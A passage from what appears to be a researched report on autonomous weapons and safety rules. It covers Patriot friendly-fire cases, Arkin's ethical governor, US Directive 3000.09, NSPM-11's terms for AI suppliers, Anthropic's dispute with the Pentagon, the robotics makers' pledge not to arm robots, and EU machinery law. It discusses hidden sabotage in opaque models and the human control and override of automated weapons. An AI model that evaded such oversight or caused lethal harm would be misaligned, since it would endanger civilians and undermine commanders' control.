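The next day, an American F-16's instruments indicated that a Patriot radar had locked on to it, and the pilot fired at the radar and damaged it. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The software had reported a ballistic missile, and the battery was in automatic firing mode with its launchers on standby. When an officer ordered the launchers made ready, the Patriot fired without an order to shoot.

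A rule requiring human approval would have prevented the launch against the F/A-18, but a person approved the shot at the Tornado. The crew had too little time and information to question the software, so their approval added little protection. Bad data can mislead people even without time pressure. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

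The Patriot crews also faced a statistical problem, because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a month, while Patriots had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms and nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the system for the US Army, counted 11 engagements by American crews, two of them against friendly aircraft.

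The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, a design meant for heavy missile attacks, and recommended more control by operators. But a crew that pauses to check an alarm has less time to stop a real missile. Hawley added that an operator without enough expertise to challenge the software provides little real supervision. An army that wants human judgement therefore has to train its operators better and accept slower firing.

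### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed building the restraint into the machine. In a 2007 report funded by the US Army, and in the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he described an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack the robot's control system proposes. Permission to fire is off by default, and the governor turns it on only at the end of these steps:

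1. It converts sensor data into statements, such as that the target is a tank, is inside the permitted area and is 50 metres from a mosque.
2. It tests the attack against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Breaking any of them blocks the attack.
3. It checks that the robot's orders actually require an attack on this target. If they don't, the robot holds fire.
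4. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position, and looks for an effective option with acceptable harm. A more important target justifies a higher limit. If no option qualifies, the robot holds fire.

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in a simulation in which a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the strike because of a rule protecting cultural property. They based the scene on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces held fire on about 190 suspected Taliban at a funeral.

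A human operator can overrule the governor by stopping an attack it has permitted or ordering one it has blocked. Arkin proposed that two people should have to authorise an order to carry out a blocked attack, and that the system should record the override for later review. The governor's decisions therefore take priority over the robot's mission but not over its commanders' orders. If the governor blocked many lawful attacks, soldiers would have the same reason to override it as factory workers have to bypass a safety guard that gets in the way of their work.

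Arkin argued that such robots could eventually behave better than human soldiers. A robot feels no anger or fear, and it can risk destruction to confirm a target before firing. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. However, holding fire to confirm a target depends on the army treating the robot as expendable. An owner who put the machine's survival first, as in Langford's joke, would lose this advantage.

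Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, objected that the governor depends on information that robots cannot reliably obtain. Sensors might detect a person, but the law of war defines a civilian largely as someone who is not a combatant, which is hard to program. Telling a fighter from a farmer with a rifle can require understanding what people intend. Sharkey also argued that no formula can weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it may be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander for an autonomous weapon's decisions.

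The Patriot cases support Sharkey's point about information. If a governor had received the label "missile" for the Tornado, it would have detected no civilians or friendly aircraft to protect. Object recognition has improved greatly since 2009, and CSIS describes automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine, so Sharkey's doubts about sensors now apply less to tanks and radars. They still apply strongly to people, whose status can depend on whether they are surrendering or wounded.

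Arkin argues for military robots by comparing them with human soldiers, much as others argue for releasing self-driving cars once they are safer than human drivers. A robot could make mistakes and still kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. But somebody would have to show this in realistic conditions, and Arkin later supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until that was possible. He responded to concerns about accountability by saying that operators should formally accept responsibility before a mission. A court would then know whom to blame, but the operator would be no better able to predict the robot's behavior.

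### What US policy requires

The main American rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by what the operator does, whatever technology they use:

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | A missile that homes in on a chosen tank |
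| Autonomous | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | A drone that searches an area for radars and attacks them |
| Operator-supervised, a type of autonomous weapon | Selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can intervene before damage becomes unacceptable | An air-defence battery in automatic mode |

The boundary between the first two categories can be hard to apply. An operator may select a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security gives the example of drones sent to attack a formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. If the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive and they search for the individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator still selected the targets.

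The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service says that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that human judgement does not require manual control. A commander could satisfy the standard by deciding where, when and why to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive, but the directive does not require this.

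The official in charge of the policy told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It requires testing and legal review, and most new autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will operate within the area and time its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions from an operator.

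Four classes of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to be autonomous;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by targeting equipment;
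- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would appear to qualify for the second exemption, although Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in 2003. The exemption makes sense because such defenses must react quickly, and it leaves the testing requirements in place. But a weapon intended to hit equipment can still kill people if its software misclassifies a crewed aircraft as a missile.

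The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver doesn't remove the requirements for testing, legal review or human judgement, but the directive doesn't define "urgent" or set a time limit. The Congressional Research Service notes that the defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

A unit could also weaken human authorisation by changing how it uses a weapon. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but that its operator makes the final decision to attack. To prevent such changes, the directive requires senior approval for a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless an exemption applies. It also forbids commanders to switch a weapon to an unapproved use, though this rule works only if someone checks that they comply.

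The directive also allows a trade-off between safety and usefulness, similar to the one in factories, where a robot arm that never moved would be safe but useless. It requires designers to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It specifically rules out seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", which would leave the weapon with no military use.

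Outsiders can't judge how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

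### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also sets terms for companies that supply AI. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive had become public by early December. Congress may know of changes that aren't public, because the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

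Trump's instructions could lead to looser or stricter rules. He told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that AI systems are reliable and that people can monitor and correct them. He did not say whether the Pentagon should keep the human-judgement standard. CSIS wants faster adoption but also recommends extending the directive to software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, which would bring more systems under review.

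A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn that a rushed revision might shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). His questions included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether enemies might provoke accidents to make the United States lose its foreign bases. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. The military does have its own reason to prevent friendly fire, but a weapon can reliably hit what its commander intended and still harm civilians nearby.

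Cuts to testing could matter as much as the new wording. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make the existing review a legal requirement and create a database of failures and near misses. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check the weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The services also test weapons, so the effect would depend on how much of the office's work they took over.

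### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component command. Planners aim to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and to have the new command operating by 1 October 2027.

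A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but planners quoted in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act. The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange" with the enemy. A single command could make weapons safer by using common tests and sharing accident reports. It could also make them less safe if its leaders earn promotion mainly for speed and volume.

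Hegseth has already changed how officials record delays in a related programme. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that, in a memo dated 5 November, he told senior officials to report any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". The memo still provides for legal reviews, and the equipment includes jammers as well as weapons that fire. But officials now create a record when they refuse a request, with no way to record any friendly aircraft that the refusal may have saved.

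## Can a military customer make suppliers drop their limits?

Armed forces buy much of their robotics and AI from companies that also sell to civilians, and some of those companies restrict how any customer may use their products. In the story "Little Lost Robot", a government got U.S. Robots to shorten the First Law by offering a fortune and threatening anti-robot legislation. In 2026 the US government similarly used contracts and threats against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Robot makers have faced less open pressure, and their main limit on military use is a voluntary promise.

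### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter, which Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) printed in full. They promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", which include robot dogs and humanoids, or the software they write for them, and not to help others do so. They said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and explore technical features that might prevent misuse.

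Their motive was partly commercial. People had been posting videos of off-the-shelf robots fitted with weapons, and some showed Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot, according to Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots*. Robert Playter, then the company's chief executive, said that society would broadly accept the technology only if the public could trust it. In Asimov's fiction, robot makers had much the same reason for building robots that could not walk without a human rider.

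The pledge does not stop its signatories from selling an army an unarmed robot for scouting. They said they were not objecting to "existing technologies that nations and their government agencies use" to defend themselves. The pledge also does not provide for an inspector or a penalty. The signatories admitted that their commitment was not enough and asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

Nobody has shown publicly that any of the six armed a robot itself, but other people have armed robots like theirs:

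- By December 2022, Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) had added a link to a video of a drone dropping off a Chinese robot dog with a machine gun on its back.
- In 2023 US marines in California test-fired a rocket launcher mounted on a robot dog that looked like Unitree's Go1.
- In 2024 an Ohio company began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower for $9,420, apparently built on another Unitree model.
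- Also in 2024, Chinese soldiers showed a rifle-carrying robot dog, again resembling a Unitree product, during an exercise with Cambodia.

Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military, and it asks customers not to make dangerous modifications. Boston Dynamics was more forceful in 2021, when it condemned an art collective's project that put a paintball gun on its Spot robot. Its conditions of sale forbid using the robot to harm or intimidate people.

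If Unitree's denial is true, the pledge's signatories have not armed robots themselves, but others have still put weapons on the robots they make. An army can buy a robot dog through a dealer without telling the maker what it is for. Technical barriers are also hard to design. A rifle weighs 3 or 4 kilograms, no more than many cameras and sensors, so a robot can't detect one by its weight. A maker could switch off a misused robot remotely, but only if the robot stays connected to the maker's servers. Open Robotics has even less control, because it maintains free software that anyone, including an army, may copy.

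### Ghost Robotics and Foundation

Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company whose robot dogs patrol US Air Force bases, did not sign the pledge. In October 2021 a gun maker displayed one of Ghost's robots with a remotely operated rifle at an army trade show in Washington. Jiren Parikh, then Ghost's chief executive, told TechCrunch that the company did not make the weapons and would not dictate to government customers how they used its robots. Ghost did restrict sales to the United States and allied governments. In 2024 the US Army took an armed version to Saudi Arabia for tests against drones. Ghost's refusal to restrict military use evidently did not put off investors, as the South Korean arms maker LIG Nex1 bought a majority of the company that year for about $240 million.

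Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024, went further by marketing a humanoid for combat. NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* describes the company as breaking ranks with the makers that signed the pledge, though Foundation had never signed it. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that Foundation first pitched its robots for factories and warehouses, then turned to defence during 2025. A former employee told the local news site that nobody was comfortable with the change and that at least two people resigned.

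Published figures for Foundation's military contracts differ widely:

| Source | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* | $24 million | Research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force, some inherited from an acquired company |
| Abdullahi (2026), in *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* | At least $18 million | NBC Bay Area's review of federal contracting data |
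| Focal News | $3.22 million | Four contracts held by a subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics, and no $24 million contract awarded to Foundation |

Some of the difference may come from counting awards to Boardwalk's research partner, IHMC. Either way, the contracts are small and mainly for research and logistics, and The Next Web notes that none is a production order. They are weak evidence that the Pentagon has created a market for armed humanoids.

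Foundation's claims about combat testing are also doubtful. The Next Web reported that two of Foundation's Phantom robots went to Ukraine in February 2026. But a journalist who accompanied the team told Focal News that the robots never crossed the border, and Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology organisation, said no demonstration took place. In July a Phantom failed to load mortar shells in 15 minutes. A former marine who watched a video of the attempt said the army would do better to build an automatic turret.

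Foundation's stated policy is that a human operator makes the final decision to use lethal force. According to The Next Web, this policy conflicts with the company's aim to reduce remote control over time. The two are compatible if Foundation automates walking and carrying but leaves the decision to fire to a person. The greater danger is that a struggling company will give up the policy if a customer asks. Michael LeBlanc, a Foundation cofounder, sued the company and its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, on 2 December 2026. According to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026), LeBlanc alleges that Pathak fired him for objecting to missed wages and a $4.6 million company loan that Pathak had used to buy a house. Foundation gave "embezzlement, misappropriation, or fraud" as its reason for dismissing him.

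*SF Robotics Startup Founders Sue Each Other Over Millions* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that within a week the founders were suing each other, and production had reached less than 1 per cent of Foundation's most ambitious target. LeBlanc's reported allegations concern money, not safety rules. But he says the company owes suppliers and creditors about $7 million, and a company with such debts would find it hard to refuse a large buyer's terms.

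### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was already a military supplier when its dispute with the Pentagon began. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The military used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation, but Anthropic excluded its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), Anthropic enforced these limits through the terms of its contract and safeguards built into Claude.

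On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). Defense One (2026) quotes its instruction to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Such a clause lets the government use a product for every legal purpose, whatever the supplier's own limits. Defense One explains that military uses of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard for force in general, not a stricter one for AI. The dispute with Anthropic then developed quickly:

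| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses to remove its two limits |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that he will designate the company a supply-chain risk; hours later OpenAI makes its own deal with the Pentagon |
| March | Anthropic sues, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the designation and Trump's order |
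| 5 June | Trump signs NSPM-11, a memorandum with new terms for AI suppliers |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the designation was unlawful |

The Pentagon offered new contract wording before Anthropic refused. The company said the offer made "virtually no progress" on either limit, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Officials had also threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to force Anthropic to comply, DW reported. Amodei pointed out that this threat, which treated Claude as essential to national security, contradicted the other, which treated Anthropic as a danger to it.

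A supply-chain-risk designation normally applies to suppliers whose products an enemy could sabotage. Anthropic could lose much more than its military contract from the designation, because Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law let Hegseth restrict only the use of Claude in military work.

Being blacklisted can hurt a supplier much more than losing a military contract. Suppose a supplier earns $1 billion a year, including $50 million from the armed forces and $400 million from other companies that work for the armed forces. Losing the military contract costs it 5 per cent of its revenue. If a blacklisting also drives away half of the business from those other companies, the supplier loses another $200 million, which brings the total loss to 25 per cent of its revenue. The armed forces can then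 threaten a loss five times as large without spending more.

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising its views. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that Lin found officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" and could state no basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, the Pentagon kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin considered inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

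The government was expected to appeal. Anthropic was also fighting a second designation, under a different statute, in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. In April, that court had declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, which was still pending in late August. Lin's ruling limits how the government may punish a supplier, but the Pentagon can still choose not to buy from one whose terms it dislikes.

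### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government's best argument is that a contractor that decides which lawful missions its product may be used for takes part in military policy without being answerable for it. Voters can remove a president, Congress can question a defence secretary and courts can try an officer, but none of them chose Anthropic's chief executive. In NSPM-11, Trump describes a chain of command that runs "from our democratic process through civilian and military leadership" to the people who carry out missions. Commanders would also find it hard to plan if each supplier had a different list of prohibited uses.

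The government also feared losing a system during a war. At a hearing in July, its lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. It would therefore struggle to detect a change that a hostile supplier had hidden in one. That is a real security problem with any supplier, but it also gives the Pentagon more reason to take Anthropic seriously when the company warns that its model is too unreliable for a particular job.

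Anthropic disputed the claim that it wanted to run military operations, writing in a later statement that operational decisions were the military's role and that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". The distinction works reasonably well for surveillance, where a company can exclude a whole programme, but it is less clear for weapons. Letting drones choose their own targets after jamming cuts their radio link is an operational decision, yet Anthropic's limit would prevent it if the drones relied on Claude.

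Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It argued that current AI models are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", an engineering claim that could stop being true as models improve. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Test results could settle much of this disagreement, but neither side published any comparing Claude with human operators.

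Amodei said that using AI for mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. This objection doesn't depend on AI being unreliable, since a more accurate model would make the surveillance more intrusive. American agencies can already buy some commercial data about people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. An "any lawful use" clause would therefore protect people only as far as the law has caught up with the technology. Defenders of the clause can reply that Congress should close such gaps, and that a company's terms are a poor substitute for law because the company can change them without a vote.

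The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. According to a TIME article reprinted by The Independent (Uganda) (2026), Anthropic's limits matched current government protocol, but the White House refused to be bound by them. So the dispute was mainly over who could change the rules later. This mattered in practice, because within four months Trump had ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09.

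### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

The Pentagon had other suppliers to turn to. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that Hegseth had launched GenAI.mil, a service for military staff that used Google's Gemini, in December 2025. The department also planned to put Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, on classified and unclassified networks, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. In February 2026 xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

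OpenAI also agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract preserved limits much like Anthropic's. The wording OpenAI published bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit therefore depends partly on department policy, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a human decision before every attack. OpenAI said its contract refers to the policies in force when it signed, so loosening the directive later would not change the contract's terms.

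A technical condition may restrict OpenAI's models more than this wording does. The company said it would provide them only through the cloud and keep control of its own safety software. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a distant data centre, but the condition would not stop a commander at headquarters from using one to choose targets.

Days after the deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording against surveillance of Americans. Customers had also reacted, sending Claude to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. The refusal therefore brought Anthropic some new business, although free downloads earn much less than a government contract.

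Fortune reported that more than 100 Google workers asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for limits like Anthropic's. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly discourages mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

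Competition among suppliers weakens each one's power to refuse. Suppose four companies can provide a suitable model, and each is as likely to refuse a term as to accept it. If one company refuses, the buyer has no alternative only if the other three also refuse, which happens one time in eight. If there were only one other company, the buyer would have no alternative one time in two.

### Google's deleted pledge

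In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published AI principles in which it pledged not to pursue certain applications, including weapons, or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

In February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that democracies should lead the global competition over AI. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". They added that AI had become a general-purpose technology, like mobile phones, since Google wrote the original principles. The new principles still commit Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and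 human rights.

Nobody has produced evidence that the Pentagon asked Google to delete its list of limits. Five months after the deletion, the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and similar ones to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic won its contract while keeping its limits, so Google probably did not need to delete the whole list to qualify. The prospect of further military work may still have influenced Google. A company can drop a limit because it expects customers to object, and outsiders then have no demand or refusal to examine.

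### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

Trump's June memorandum has two provisions that bear directly on suppliers' limits. The first directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could no longer withdraw a model from military use on its own.

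This provision could make a weapon either safer or more dangerous. Suppose a company learns that its target-recognition software mistakes ambulances for army trucks. It could update or switch off the software in a civilian product within hours, but would need government approval to do so in a fielded weapon. An official who thought the weapon was urgently needed could delay the repair. But the same rule would stop a supplier from quietly raising a detection threshold to reduce false alarms, because that would also be a material change.

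It is less clear whether the rule covers refusals that a company trains into its model before delivery, which require no further action by the supplier. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be "steerable", and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. An agency could use this requirement to ask for a version with fewer refusals.

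The second provision orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The provision also covers those companies' work as subcontractors. An agency can end a contract for default, which treats the supplier as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which normally means the agency pays for work already done.

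CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as a requirement to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use, and Breaking Defense reads it similarly, but the provision does not contain those words. A company that disabled a fielded system would clearly violate the policies, while one that stated its limits before signing and never interfered afterwards would have a better defence. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), describes the memorandum as an attempt to compel AI companies to comply with the administration's policies. Because the rule is unclear and breaking it could mean losing every contract, cautious suppliers may give up limits that it does not forbid.

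The memorandum bars unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible for compliance, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) emphasises clear lines of accountability. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil-liberties group EPIC accused the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law. The ban on unlawful surveillance also doesn't address Anthropic's main objection, which concerned surveillance that might be legal.

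Agencies can keep an excluded supplier for up to a year if national security requires it and the agency's head reports the exception to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense noted that the National Security Agency was already using Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A supplier with an unusually capable product can therefore keep some bargaining power even after a public fight. Trump also ordered agencies to bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors, which would gradually reduce that power by making each supplier easier to replace.

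### Do military terms reach civilian products?

A supplier can make a separate version for a large buyer and leave everyone else's unchanged. Anthropic has done this with the custom models for national security customers that Amodei's statement mentions. When Anthropic announced them in 2025, it said that they refused less often when working with classified information. The public versions of Claude kept their own settings. NSPM-11 also allows agencies to use customised AI where a commercial product is unsuitable.

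Whether a supplier maintains separate civilian and military versions depends partly on cost. Suppose a robot maker sells 10,000 civilian robots a year with a speed limit that owners can't switch off, and an army wants to be able to switch it off. Maintaining separate software costs $3 million a year. If civilian buyers would pay $200 more for a robot with a locked limit, the lock brings in an extra $2 million a year, so the maker earns more by selling everyone the unlocked version. If it sells 20,000 civilian robots a year, the lock brings in $4 million and the maker keeps both versions. This calculation doesn't include harm to visitors and passers-by.

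A change made for military customers can reach other customers more easily through a written policy than through software, because a company often has one policy for all its customers. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, for every customer the policy covered. The company said it wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity, and it kept a ban on developing or using weapons. Google's deletion of its list also affected the whole company. These are the clearest cases of companies relaxing a general rule at least partly with military customers in mind, but neither shows that a civilian product became more dangerous.

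Nobody has documented a robot maker weakening a protective rule in a civilian robot because a military customer wanted it relaxed. In the known cases, soldiers and others instead added weapons to robots that companies had designed for civilians. Until 2016 the American company iRobot sold both bomb-disposal robots and Roomba vacuum cleaners, but the machines had so little in common that there was no obvious reason for a change to one to affect the other.

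Humanoids could be different, because makers hope to sell the same body and software for many jobs. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* reports that Foundation builds its robots for both commercial and military customers, and Pathak has said that weapons tests on them could begin in 2027. A soldier might want the robot to push through a crowd or force a door, while a warehouse needs it to stop before it hurts anyone. If both robots ran the same control program, they might differ only in a few settings, and a technician who loaded the military settings by mistake would remove the warehouse workers' protection. Foundation has built too few robots for anyone to know whether this happens.

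## What can law, standards and contracts do about the pressure?

A firm may weaken a safety rule because keeping it would reduce sales, because other people bear most of the harm, or because it expects nobody to notice. Lawmakers, insurers and customers have different tools to address each of these reasons. Most of these tools don't apply to armed forces, because civil safety law usually exempts weapons.

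### Minimum rules for every competitor

In the two-firm game, each company drops its safeguard because keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage. A law that makes both companies keep the safeguard removes the disadvantage. For robots, the most important law of this kind is the Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to machines sold in the EU wherever they come from, and it has something to say about all five ways of weakening the rule on the warehouse cart:

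| Weakening | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Switching off the scanner in some aisles | The maker must consider predictable misuse and design the cart to prevent abnormal use that creates a risk |
| Finishing the junction before stopping | Nothing may keep the cart from stopping after a stop command |
| Moving the trigger from 2 metres to 1 | The maker sets the limits of each safety function, and the controls must block changes that could create a hazard |
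| Stopping only for people who wear a tag | The maker must assess the risk to anyone in the danger zone, including visitors |
| Dropping the weekly scanner test | The maker must make the scanner testable and supply any special equipment the test needs |

The last requirement gives the least protection, because the regulation governs how makers design machines and does not require a warehouse to carry out the test. Employers have separate duties under workplace safety law.

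The regulation also requires designers to take account of several principles for reducing fatigue, including "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". That could apply to a robotic warehouse where software decides how soon a picker has to lift the next item. But a principle that designers must consider is much weaker than a fixed limit, such as the 1,940 picks a shift that Amazon's own researchers calculated.

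For most machines, the maker checks its own product against the regulation. An independent body must assess any safety function that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but the regulation doesn't define that phrase. The compliance firm Cristal Standards (2025) calls this a grey area and thinks the term covers more than many engineers assume. Makers whose software is hardest to test have the most to gain from a narrow reading. For example, a humanoid's maker might train software to recognise people and then freeze it so that it stops learning. If frozen software doesn't count as self-evolving, the maker may be able to approve it without an independent assessment, provided it follows a recognised standard.

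Robots with AI safety functions would also have had to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempted machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements to avoid overlap. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months, a robot's AI safety function will have to meet the general machinery rules but not the more detailed AI rules on matters such as training data and human oversight. The amendment commits the Commission to a consistent level of protection, so it delays the detailed rules without clearly weakening them, at least until the Commission publishes its wording.

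There is good evidence that enforcing safety rules reduces injuries. California's workplace safety agency used to choose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared these firms with similar eligible firms that the agency didn't choose. They found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. The Machinery Regulation leaves inspections and penalties to national governments, so a country that rarely inspects robots would probably benefit much less from it.

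### Standards and the people who write them

The Machinery Regulation mostly sets aims, and engineers look to standards for the numbers. ISO 10218 is not binding in itself, but EU authorities presume that a maker meets the law if it follows a standard the Commission has officially recognised for that purpose. A maker may use another method, but then has to show that it works. Customers can also make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a purchase contract. A court may treat a departure from a standard as a sign of negligence.

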